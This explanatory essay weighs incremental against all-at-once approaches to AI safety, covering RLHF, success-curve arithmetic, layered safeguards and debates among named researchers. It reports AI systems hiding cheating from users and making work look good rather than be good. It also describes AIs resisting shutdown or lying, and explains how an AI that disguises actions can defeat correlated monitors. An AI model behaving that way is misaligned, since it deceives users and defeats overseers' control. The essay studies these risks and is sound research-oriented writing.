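# Incremental and all-at-once approaches to AI safety, and whether partial progress is worth pursuing

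## What the dispute is about

AI safety is research and engineering aimed at reducing serious harm from artificial intelligence. Much of the disagreement in the field about how to do this is over two claims. The first is that safety work is worth doing now even if it doesn't solve the whole problem, because nobody will do that in a single step. The second is that some of this work also speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI, for instance by making AI products more useful and so more profitable to build.

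A person can accept both claims, but must then judge which effect is larger. Some critics reject the first claim because they think a partial solution may be useless against an AI far more intelligent than its builders.

The incremental approach means improving safety in steps that each help but do not solve the whole problem. The all-at-once approach means working on a complete solution to the central problem, on the view that anything less will fail. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that the aim is to make the situation better, not to make it good. His model is farm animal welfare. Many advocates had been trying to turn individuals vegan or hoping for a legal ban on factory farming. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy instead asked grocers and fast-food chains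 to pledge to use only cage-free eggs, a change that cost the companies little, and the companies began to agree. Karnofsky thinks AI companies could adopt many similarly cheap measures. He says he is not neutral, since his wife is Anthropic's president.

### Alignment, capabilities and superintelligence

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, which includes more than their literal instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to align OpenAI's models with unspoken wishes too, such as that the model stay truthful and avoid causing harm. Capabilities are what a system is able to do, regardless of its aims or how people use it. A model that can write a working computer virus has that capability even if it refuses every request for one.

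Alignment research is one part of safety work, which also includes security and monitoring. In practice, alignment and capabilities overlap because people usually build systems to be good at something. A "capabilities externality" is a gain in general capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that a superintelligence need not be as powerful as physics allows. He adds that large organizations do not already qualify, although they outperform individuals at many things. In an example he borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Microsoft, or even the whole of Brazil, would probably have done little better against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2000 than its best single player.

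The people in this dispute worry most about a catastrophe Carlsmith calls loss of control. He says an AI "goes rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for example by resisting shutdown or lying about its motives. Loss of control occurs when AIs go rogue on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. The AIs would not have to act as one. Carlsmith points out that humans became the dominant species even though no single group of them runs the world.

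### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Much of the argument over safety research and capabilities concerns one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

A language model is first trained to continue text, using an enormous collection of human writing. At that stage it contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was." It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had RLHF and other further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

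Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT, and their recipe became the standard one. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different outputs that the models had produced for the same prompt. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. It reads a piece of text and returns a score.
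3. The model from step one answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. No person rated the answers during this step.

Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting fresh comparisons on the improved model each time.

The scores have a definite meaning. In the usual version, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

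P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores imply an even chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead implies a chance of about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced toxic text about a quarter less often when prompted to be respectful, but it did not do significantly better on two tests of bias.

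Two features of RLHF matter for the dispute. First, it teaches a model what certain people approve of, and Ouyang and colleagues said these were mostly their own contractors and researchers, not humanity at large. Second, the reward model only approximates those people's judgment. Lambert explains that if a developer optimizes too hard against it, the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving, which is called over-optimization.

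RLHF is now only one part of this later training. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert places it between basic training in following instructions and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. He says RLHF mainly affects style and hard-to-quantify preferences, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

### Three questions in one

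People who argue about "incremental" safety work often conflate questions about the research method, the standard of success and the timing, even though answering one does not settle the others.

The disagreement over method is whether to take small subproblems one at a time or go straight for the central problem. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, favors the central problem. In the discussion under his post *So you want to make marginal progress*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, objected that in many fields most of the work consists of making small components function slightly better. Wentworth answered that in such fields someone has already solved the hard central problem. Where it is unsolved, he argued, progress on subproblems is unlikely to carry over to whatever new approach finally solves it. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at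 OpenAI from 2017, sides with the incremental approach, as Greenblatt does. He thinks researchers can hardly make headway on the harder alignment problems until they have implemented basic solutions. Carlsmith fits neither camp neatly. He asks for much less than perfect alignment, which sounds incremental, but he deliberately works on an especially hard version of the problem, the one that full superintelligence poses.

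The standard of success is how well aligned an AI has to be. The label "all-at-once" can mislead here, because its best-known representatives, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, say on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they don't see alignment as all-or-nothing. They accept that designers who really knew what they were doing could build an AI with some tolerance for error and still get an excellent outcome. But they think a "partially aligned" AI would probably be catastrophic, since good behavior 95 percent of the time does not translate into a future that is mostly fine. They therefore allow some tolerance in the standard, at least in principle, but reject the method of correcting AI by trial and error as it advances. Karnofsky is more hopeful about partial success. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he argued that humanity might avoid an AI takeover with fallible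 safety measures and some luck, and that every bit of improvement raises the odds.

Wentworth and Greenblatt also disagree about timing, or whether to do the work now or leave it for later, when researchers will know more and may have AI systems to do it for them. Here their roles are nearly reversed. Greenblatt, the incrementalist on method, can imagine AI systems taking over safety research from humans before anyone has found a fundamentally new approach to alignment. The AI systems would then do much of the hardest work later. Wentworth wants people to understand a good deal of the central problem before that hand-off. Otherwise, he argues, they will not be able to tell sound AI-written research from research that merely looks good.

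### What would count as solving alignment

Whether a piece of work is a step towards solving alignment depends on what "solving alignment" means, and people use the phrase for very different achievements. Carlsmith defines it by two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding loss of control. Benefits means that at least some people have access to the main good things superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases, whether or not they use that access. He also distinguishes several outcomes that all avoid failure, and contrasts them with more demanding standards.

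| Outcome or standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | Nobody builds superintelligent agents |
| Handling it | People build them without losing control, but cannot safely draw on their main useful abilities; they might use them only for mathematics, say, or under heavy restrictions |
| Solving it | People build them without losing control and can safely draw on their main useful abilities |
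| Near-term safety | No loss of control during roughly the first few decades of superintelligence |
| Permanent safety | No loss of control, ever |
| Safety at all scales | Developers can go on safely to the most powerful AI agents possible |
| Fully competitive safety | They can do so while keeping pace with even extremely reckless rivals |
| Complete alignment | AIs fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection |

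Solving the problem in Carlsmith's sense does not guarantee safety, even in the near term. One developer could solve it when another developer's rogue AI is already loose, or could have too little power to affect what reckless rivals do. Carlsmith accepts this because the developer would at least have safe superintelligent help with whatever comes next, including deciding whether to build anything more powerful.

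The argument for insisting on complete alignment, as Carlsmith reconstructs it, begins with a superintelligent AI that has long-term goals of its own. It pursues them so effectively that neither outside restraints nor inner rules such as "don't lie" can hold it back. It will not let people correct it or switch it off. If its goals are even slightly wrong, the future it brings about is worth nothing. Carlsmith does not take any of these steps for granted. He thinks that limits on what an AI can do probably have a role, that rule-like motives can probably help, and that people should not give up on being able to shut an AI down.

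The case for the incremental approach depends heavily on how much alignment is needed, so two researchers could agree about everything a technique does and still disagree about whether it was worth developing. Suppose a technique makes models somewhat more honest and somewhat easier to correct. If only complete alignment is enough, the technique achieves little, because the remaining errors are still fatal. By Carlsmith's standard, it might help people get to their first safe superintelligent assistant.

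### Where alignment stands in 2026

Nobody has solved alignment in Carlsmith's sense, if only because nobody has built a superintelligence, but some researchers have become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a survey of opinion from early 2026, reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. These researchers are more optimistic partly because models trained on human writing have picked up a fair understanding of human values, and because progress has been gradual enough for developers to learn from their mistakes.

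Some measurements support the optimism. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, describes automated auditing in *Alignment is not solved*: one AI puts the model in a staged situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave, and another AI judges the result. By this measure, which Leike calls very imperfect, Anthropic's models improved a lot over six months of 2025. He also told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman. Models have become considerably more capable since then.

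Greenblatt's April 2026 report for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, is less encouraging. He wrote that AI systems that cheat on a task often fail to mention it, even to a user who would obviously want to know. In his experience, AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially when the work is hard to check. If he is right, an audit in which one AI judges another's behavior could well overstate the progress.

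Several more familiar problems also remain open. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) lists adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs that an attacker designs to make a model misbehave), dishonesty, and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted). The post comes from an alignment researcher who has many plans for improving alignment but disagrees with those who think it is already good enough for AI systems to take over the research.

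## How much a small improvement in safety is worth

People on both sides of the dispute use a success curve to picture how much making AI somewhat safer, without solving alignment, changes the probability of catastrophe. The curve relates the amount of safety work people have done to the probability of avoiding catastrophe. They usually assume it is S-shaped, so the same amount of progress matters little near the bottom, a great deal in the middle and little again near the top.

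### The success curve

The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic function:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and x is the amount of progress, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P), or "log-odds." Even odds correspond to x = 0, and each additional unit of progress multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whatever the starting odds.

However, the gain in probability depends heavily on the starting point. The slope of the curve is P(1 − P), which is highest when success and failure are equally likely and falls towards zero as either becomes nearly certain.

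| One unit of progress | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From x = −10 to −9 | 0.005% | 0.012% | 0.008 |
| From x = −5 to −4 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| From x = −0.5 to 0.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 |
| From x = 4 to 5 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 |

Someone who thinks the chance of success is already 98 percent therefore has as little reason to value one more improvement as someone who thinks it is below 1 percent. Garriga-Alonso's decision to quit his safety job fits the optimistic end of the curve.

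Nobody has measured x for AI, and safety progress has no agreed unit. The logistic formula is a convenient choice, and other S-shaped formulas would lead to the same conclusion. The disagreement is about where humanity is on the curve.

### Whether humanity is near the bottom

Yudkowsky described the curve in 2017 in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue about computer security from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where he works. In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a startup whose drones will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. The head of the project shows no interest in how thieves might fool the drones. Amber asks a security expert, Coral, to give him a few tips, because she thinks even raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 percent would be valuable.

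Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success still rounds to 0.0 percent. Coral would think differently about a project that began with a 15 percent chance, because the same fivefold improvement would raise that chance to 47 percent.

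Coral is so pessimistic because a team cannot add security to a finished product, and an adviser without authority cannot make a careless leader careful. She suggests that Amber's best hope is a different project under a different leader. Her advice that people near the bottom of the curve should look for another starting point before working on small improvements resembles the all-at-once approach.

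By 2022 Yudkowsky had concluded that humanity's chance of survival was near zero. Doubling it, he wrote, would take it from 0 percent to 0 percent. He thought, for example, that interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside AI models, would at best let someone at a leading company warn that a model might be planning to deceive its operators. Nobody would know how to build a model that wouldn't, and the company's managers would carry on because competitors were close behind.

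To keep people motivated, Yudkowsky suggested that they aim to help humanity "die with dignity," measured in log-odds of survival. A project that doubles humanity's odds of survival earns one bit of dignity, however poor the odds remain. The phrase was partly a joke, but his low estimate of those odds was serious, and a plurality of MIRI's research leadership shared it. He added that he had worked hardest when he put the chance of survival at around 50 percent, because a given gain in log-odds raises the probability of survival most at that point.

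Early work looks more valuable when progress is measured in bits, or doublings of the odds of success, than in percentages. Going from odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against to even odds takes about 20 doublings. The first ten raise the chance of success only to about 0.1 percent, and the next ten raise it to 50 percent. All the doublings are equally necessary, so whoever supplies the third contributes as much as whoever supplies the eighteenth, provided that others supply the rest. Yudkowsky accepted this arithmetic but expected only a handful of projects to contribute a few bits each.

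Log-odds can mislead when used as a goal. One reader compared a plan that gives a certain 0.5 percent chance of survival with a gamble that has equal odds of giving a 0.1 percent or a 1 percent chance. The gamble is better because its overall chance of survival is 0.55 percent, but its average log-odds are worse, at about −5.8 compared with −5.3. Log-odds are useful for recording progress over a long effort, but the choice between two final plans should depend on the probability of survival.

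Karnofsky replied in 2023 that humanity is not stuck at the bottom of the logistic curve. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 percent even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. From 10 percent, one unit of progress on the curve adds about 13 percentage points. He thought that people who are sure of doom have the burden of proof, because a takeover is a fairly specific event and nobody has shown that it is certain. He also wrote that most successful human ventures look messy up close, and safety measures with large flaws may likewise still prevent a takeover.

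In Karnofsky's hopeful scenario, ordinary training with some basic checks might produce AIs of roughly human ability that do what people intend. These AIs might come to outnumber misaligned ones, and they could help with alignment research and watch for dangerous projects. Karnofsky said that the picture was vague and that each part could go wrong. One of his reasons for hope, that the leading models of early 2023 received very little reinforcement learning, has since weakened. He guessed that this would get worse, and it has, as developers have added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

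The disagreement affects what people should work on. If only a miracle can help, as Karnofsky describes the pessimists' outlook, little matters except buying time and supporting unusually brilliant researchers. If humanity is on the steep part of the curve, duller work matters too, such as monitoring, security, communicating clearly and earning a good reputation with regulators.

### When nobody knows how much work is enough

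A success curve with a gentle slope may seem to assume that AI can be partly safe. It need not. Suppose the outcome is strictly all-or-nothing: people avoid catastrophe if the total amount of safety work, W, reaches some requirement, T, and otherwise they don't. If everyone knew T, only the step that reached it would make a difference. Nobody does, so the value of a step of size d is the probability that the requirement lies within that step:

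Gain = P(W < T ≤ W + d)

Adding up these gains as the amount of work increases produces a success curve. Uncertainty about how much work is required is enough to make the curve slope upward, even though the outcome is all-or-nothing.

We can divide the possibilities into easy worlds, where the work that will happen anyway is enough; hopeless worlds, where no realistic amount is enough; and a middle range, where extra work could decide the result. If a person gives the middle range a 5 percent probability, spread evenly, a step that covers a tenth of the range adds half a percentage point to the chance of success. If they give it 60 percent, the same step adds 6 points. The value of the step does not depend on how the remaining probability is split between easy and hopeless worlds.

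Covering a tenth of the range could take a great deal of work. One rough estimate from early 2026, made largely with the help of chatbots, is that people spent 15,000 to 30,000 person-years on making steam engines safe, and about 3.5 million on rocketry up to the end of the Apollo program. The same estimate puts AI safety so far at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. Suppose the field has done 10,000 person-years of work, the middle range extends from there to 3.5 million, and each doubling is equally likely to be the one that suffices. Covering a tenth of that range would then mean increasing the field's total work so far by about 80 percent.

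On the same assumptions, one researcher's year of work adds about a thousandth of a percentage point for the person who gives the middle range 60 percent. With 8 billion lives at stake, that is equivalent to saving about 80,000 people. For the person who gives the middle range 5 percent, the figure is about 7,000. These numbers are only as reliable as the assumptions, and they leave out any harm the work does. Still, they show that incremental work would have value even if the middle range were small, though a more promising project could more easily do more good, and side effects could more easily outweigh the benefit.

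People are also unsure where they are on the success curve, and this uncertainty can make a step more valuable to a pessimist. Someone might be 90 percent sure that x is around −10 but give a 10 percent chance that it is around 0. For this person, one unit of progress raises the probability of success by about 2.5 percentage points, almost all of it from the case where x is around 0.

Yudkowsky warned against similar-sounding reasoning, in which people assume that their plan can work because otherwise everyone is dead anyway. He wrote that people who do this rarely stop at one convenient assumption, and soon they are planning for a world that is very unlikely to exist. His warning is a good reason not to ignore the hopeless cases, but it is not an objection to the 2.5-point calculation, which only gives each case its proper weight.

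### Whether the middle range is nearly empty

The best-known argument that the middle range is tiny comes from Wentworth. In a 2022 essay, he argued that humanity probably survives if the iterative design loop works for AI, meaning that people can build something, see what goes wrong, fix it, and repeat. He concluded that people who want to improve the odds should concentrate on worlds where the loop fails, for instance because training hides faults instead of removing them. He thought RLHF was an especially bad strategy for this reason.

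A critic in the comments called this a false dichotomy, arguing that the loop might work to any degree and that humanity would survive only above some threshold. Techniques such as RLHF remove some faults and hide others, but they could still make the loop work better. Whether that would be enough for humanity to survive depends on where the threshold lies.

Wentworth replied that the research would make no difference, because iteration happens without it. Customers notice problems in AI products, engineers record and fix bugs, and companies pay testers to find more. Developers would also train away the faults they could see, whether or not any alignment researcher worked on RLHF. So even if RLHF turned out to be part of the answer, a researcher who had worked on it would not have improved the chance of survival.

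The critic then described two kinds of middle world. In one, RLHF works, but only because researchers studied it and related techniques well in advance. In the other, it fails, but seeing its failures early helps researchers find something better. Wentworth agreed that he was making a substantive claim that such worlds are rare enough to ignore. He wrote that it would take a strange accident for ordinary commercial iteration to fall short and the small extra amount from alignment research to be just enough.

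The critic pointed out that Wentworth had also put the probability that the loop fails for very powerful AI close to 1, which implies one large group of hard worlds and hardly any easy ones. Wentworth said that was fair, and that he had chosen the version of the argument that needed the fewest assumptions. The critic still thought it might be best to aim at worlds where humanity narrowly succeeds or fails, even if they made up 5 percent of the total rather than 50. Wentworth doubted that doing slightly more of what everyone already does is ever the best use of effort. He said that if the loop mostly worked, the remaining danger would come from unusual failures that it handles badly, for which another method would be better suited.

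One of the two separate claims Wentworth relies on is that the requirement is probably far from the present level of work. Neither he nor the critic had data on this, and they were mostly comparing intuitions.

The other claim, that commerce supplies the needed iteration, is easier to check. It is convincing for faults that customers notice and dislike, but weaker for faults they can't see. The unreported cheating that Greenblatt described, for example, persisted after years of commercial pressure to make AI reliable. Companies also have less commercial reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers. Safety researchers who work on hidden faults or misuse therefore probably contribute something the market would not have supplied in time.

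### Why a mostly aligned AI might not be mostly safe

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the value of partial progress for a different reason. They think even an AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time would probably be catastrophic. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that this argument holds whether capabilities advance quickly or slowly. The AI in their book's story of catastrophe is not far beyond human level.

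Their standard is not especially high, either. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying he would accept a powerful AI that could carry out one decisive feat of engineering, even if it had almost a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Yudkowsky complains that nobody knows how to meet even that standard.

Suppose an AI makes 100 important decisions and has a 95 percent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. It will make about five mistakes on average, which may be manageable if people can repair them. But if any single mistake is fatal, 95 percent is far too low, because the chance of getting all 100 decisions right is only 0.6 percent.

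Even if one mistake in 100 decisions would be fatal, making an AI more reliable improves the chance of success, but by very uneven amounts. Raising its reliability on each decision from 90 to 95 percent achieves almost nothing, since the chance of making no mistakes only rises from 0.003 to 0.6 percent. Reliability of 99 percent raises that chance to 37 percent, and 99.9 percent raises it to 90 percent. The case against partial alignment therefore depends on how many decisions would be fatal to get wrong and how reliable AI can become before it makes them. It also depends on whether an AI that behaves well today will still behave well when it is more powerful, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

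One participant in an online debate about the book compared alignment to the rubber O-rings that were supposed to keep hot gas inside a booster rocket on the space shuttle *Challenger*. At launch in 1986 the O-rings were too cold to seal properly, and the shuttle was destroyed. A seal either holds the gas or it doesn't, and "good enough" alignment might likewise exist with no way to approach it gradually. Another participant replied that the comparison shows only that AI might have such a sharp threshold, while the book's argument needs one to be almost certain.

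The *Challenger* example also fits the threshold model quite well. A seal either holds or fails on any given launch, but a slightly better seal holds at slightly lower temperatures. Nobody knows in advance how cold the coldest launch day will be, so the improvement raises the chance that the seal will hold.

Accepting less than perfect safety doesn't necessarily make the problem easy, though some optimists argue that it does. Suppose researchers could make a model safe by checking every concept it uses internally, and checking 95 percent of them would bring most of the benefit. If properly checking even one concept is extremely hard, checking 95 percent of them is still out of reach.

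### How far imperfect safeguards stack

Defenders of the incremental approach often reply that no single safeguard has to be enough on its own, because developers can use several at once. A company might train a model to be honest, have a second model monitor it, restrict what it can do, and have people review its riskier actions. A disaster would then happen only if all of these safeguards failed at the same time.

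If each layer misses 20 percent of dangerous actions and the layers fail independently, two layers miss 4 percent and three miss 0.8 percent. But suppose that one dangerous action in ten gets past every layer, for example because the AI disguises it well. If each layer still misses 20 percent overall, testing the layers separately would give the same results as before, but three layers together would miss at least 10 percent.

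| Number of layers | Missed if the layers fail independently | Missed if one action in ten defeats every layer | Missed if all layers have the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% | 20% |

Three layers that share a weakness in one case out of ten let through about 13 times as many dangerous actions as three independent layers. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness hardly helps. Reducing the shared weakness from 10 percent of cases to 5 percent would help far more than adding any number of such layers.

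Accidents often have unrelated causes, so independence is a reasonable first guess for many machines. An intelligent opponent, however, looks for whatever gets past all the defenses at once. Coral similarly argues in the MIRI dialogue that ordinary testing finds the bugs that trouble many users, but not the holes that appear only when somebody searches for them. A misaligned AI more capable than its monitors could be such an opponent. The layers may also share a weakness from the start if developers build them all from the same model or train them on the judgments of people who overlook the same things.

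Stacking safeguards works best when they are of very different kinds. An AI that can fool a monitor trained much like itself may still be unable to copy itself out of a well-secured data center. The better the AI becomes at planning ways around people, the less reliable it is to estimate the chance that every layer fails by multiplying their failure rates together.

### Improving the odds or seeking a guarantee

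Carlsmith puts these considerations into a more general framework. He separates the "problem profile" from the "competence profile." The problem profile is how hard alignment really is, for example how readily training produces AIs that scheme against their developers. People can't change it, though they are uncertain about it. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles that civilization would manage to survive. The overall chance of avoiding failure is a sum over all the possibilities:

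P(avoiding failure) = sum of [P(problem profile) × P(avoiding failure, given that profile)]

The threshold model simplifies this to one number for the difficulty and another for the work done. Carlsmith concludes that people should raise competence wherever additional effort has the highest expected value, which is a different aim from ensuring safety whatever the problem profile turns out to be. He warns that concentrating on "provably safe" AI could lead people to neglect more modest measures that are easier to achieve.

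His other example is a world in which a breakthrough lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a superintelligence that can easily take over the planet. A policy designed to be safe even in that world might require a highly coercive world government, which would bring many other dangers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance that alignment is easy, a 40 percent chance that it is moderately hard and a 30 percent chance that it is very hard, and that the chances of success in these cases are 95, 40 and 2 percent respectively. The overall chance of success is then about 45 percent. Work that raises success in the moderate case from 40 to 50 percent adds 4 percentage points to the overall chance. Work that triples success in the very hard case, from 2 to 6 percent, adds 1.2 points. A complete solution that worked in every case would add about 55 points, so a project seeking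 one would need about a 7 percent chance of finding it to be as valuable as the 4-point improvement.

The all-at-once approach can therefore be the better choice, but only if the estimates favor it. Someone who puts the probability of the very hard case at 90 percent, or who thinks the 10-point improvement in the moderate case is unrealistic, would rank the projects differently. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard. He still wants people to improve the chances in that case, and objects to plans that amount to accepting death if alignment turns out to be difficult.

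He names three ways of raising competence. Safety progress increases the power of the AI that developers can build safely. Risk evaluation shows them how close they are to that limit. Capability restraint keeps them from going past it. What a partial success can achieve therefore depends on restraint. A technique that is reliable only for moderately powerful AI lets developers use that AI safely, perhaps for more safety research, if they would stop at the limit. If they would go on regardless, the technique might be of little help against what they build next. The interpretability warning in Yudkowsky's imagined case would be useless because the managers lack restraint.

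### A partial gain with numbers attached

It is rarely possible to measure how much a safety step changed a model, but Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, provided such a measurement in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone could download and run it. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent.

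The cuts lowered the share of tasks that the model solved from 90.5 to 81 percent, which roughly doubled its failure rate. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 percent, so the cuts removed only about 10 points, or a sixth, of a gain of about 57. The new model was safer than the one Moonshot could have released, but more dangerous than K3.

The counterfactual effect was smaller still, because attackers can choose among models. A DeepSeek model whose weights are also public, from another Chinese company, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. Between these two models, Moonshot's decision lowered the best score available to an attacker from 90.5 to 85.7 percent, or about 5 points rather than 10.

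*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports later tests of the released model by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tried both models on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks for practicing attacks. Even with the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first model with public weights to match Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June 2026. Neither model completed the hardest range. AISI did not test the version without the cuts, so its results can't show how much more dangerous that version would have been.

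The value of the cut depends on how hacking ability turns into harm. If damage rises steadily with the number of flaws an attacker can exploit, a somewhat weaker model means somewhat less damage. If a serious attack needs only a certain level of skill and both versions exceed it, the cut prevented very little. If the skill needed for some especially destructive attack lies between the two scores, the cut could have mattered a great deal. In any case, it probably provided more safety than the market would have, since most victims of hacking would not be Moonshot's customers.

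## Whether separate pieces of safety work add up

The success curve represents safety work as a single quantity, as if every piece added to the rest, but Wentworth thinks most pieces don't. He argues that the solution to the central problem of alignment will determine which other subproblems matter, and that much of the work people do before finding it will prove useless.

### The road trip

In February 2025 Wentworth explained this with a parable about friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles before online maps existed. Alice works on the main question of how to cover most of the distance, while the others try to help with smaller contributions. One looks for a good route from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, reasoning that San Luis Obispo is much closer to Los Angeles. Alice then works out that they should take Interstate 5, which runs far inland of both places, so nobody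 needs the directions from Monterey.

Those directions were fine on their own, but they didn't connect to the rest of the trip. Choosing the highway was the bottleneck, the hard central subproblem whose solution determines what the other subproblems look like. Wentworth claims that work on any other subproblem is useful only if it fits the bottleneck's solution. He thinks nobody has found that solution for alignment yet.

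Two strategies still make sense for people who aren't working on the bottleneck. They can provide something useful on any route, like a full tank of gas. In AI safety, this might mean writing better research software or training new researchers. Or they can work on subproblems that are part of every route, just as the friends have to get out of the parking lot in San Francisco and find their hotel in Los Angeles whichever highway they take.

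One commenter added that betting on a single route can also make sense if that route looks likely enough. If work specific to one route is worth 1 unit when people end up taking that route and nothing otherwise, while general work is worth 0.2 units on any route, the specific work has the higher expected value when its route has more than a 20% chance of being taken.

| Contribution | Chance that it fits | Value if it fits | Expected value |
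|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a route that is 65% likely | 65% | 1 | 0.65 |
| Subproblem shared by 12 of 20 equally likely routes | 60% | 1 | 0.60 |
| General help | 100% | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Part of only one of 20 equally likely routes | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |

With these invented numbers, general help is better if the specialized piece has less than a 20 percent chance of fitting. The parable is therefore a good argument against specialized work only for people who have little idea which route is right.

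The table also assumes that somebody will solve the bottleneck. If the chance of that is only 10 percent, all the expected values fall to a tenth. Suppose completing the trip is worth 100 units. Someone who could raise the chance of solving the bottleneck from 10 to 11 percent would then contribute 1 unit, which is more than anything in the table. This is a strong reason to work on the bottleneck directly, at least for people who can make that much difference.

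### Subproblems that many routes share

Wentworth tries to work on "robust bottlenecks," subproblems that limit progress on many approaches. His example in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) is a person in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier, the device that became the transistor. The inventor doesn't know which material or design will work, but almost any approach would benefit from ways to build prototypes quickly, including from strange materials, and to see the electric fields and charges inside them. Wentworth adds that a subproblem shared by all the approaches people have thought of is also more likely to come up in approaches they haven't thought of.

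His candidate for alignment is natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds will come to use the same concepts because of how the world is structured. A gas is the standard example. Collisions between molecules quickly magnify any uncertainty about their motion. After a short time, even a superintelligence could predict only what follows from the gas's energy, volume and number of particles, so it would have the same reason as a physicist to think in those terms. If human concepts generally worked like this, researchers might be able to find them inside an AI and direct the AI towards the right ones.

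In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth described a mathematical account of part of this idea, but wrote that his group was still looking for a way to make further progress. How neural networks represent such concepts was still a wide open question. One reader objected that concepts such as love and humor may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI might not share them. Choosing a robust bottleneck is therefore also a bet, because people can misjudge how many routes contain it.

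Wentworth also warns that people can't divide a problem however they like. He retells a colleague's story in which one team collects rocks, another tests widgets, and they consult each other only about office space. The widget team considers buying a giant resonator that would constantly shake the whole building. Its manager approves because the machine doesn't affect how office space is allocated. In Wentworth's view, the problem determines where the good divisions are, and researchers have to discover them.

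He thinks interpretability researchers made this mistake, for instance, when they treated single neurons as the natural units of a network. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. But researchers learned this by trying to interpret neurons, and the failure led some to look for better units. A bad way of dividing the problem can therefore lead to a good one, if people are willing to give it up.

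### Fields in which small pieces combine

Greenblatt objected that many fields progress mainly through small improvements, and gave medicine, education and computer chess as examples. His most detailed example was making AI more capable. Different people improve the training data, the network architecture, the training algorithm and the hardware, and their gains mostly multiply. Three teams could each find a way to cut the computation needed for a result by 20 percent while hardly knowing about each other, and together their methods would reduce it to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of the original amount.

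If usefulness is the product of several factors and one of them is zero, improving the others achieves nothing. This is consistent with Wentworth's answer that fields like deep learning have already solved their central problem.

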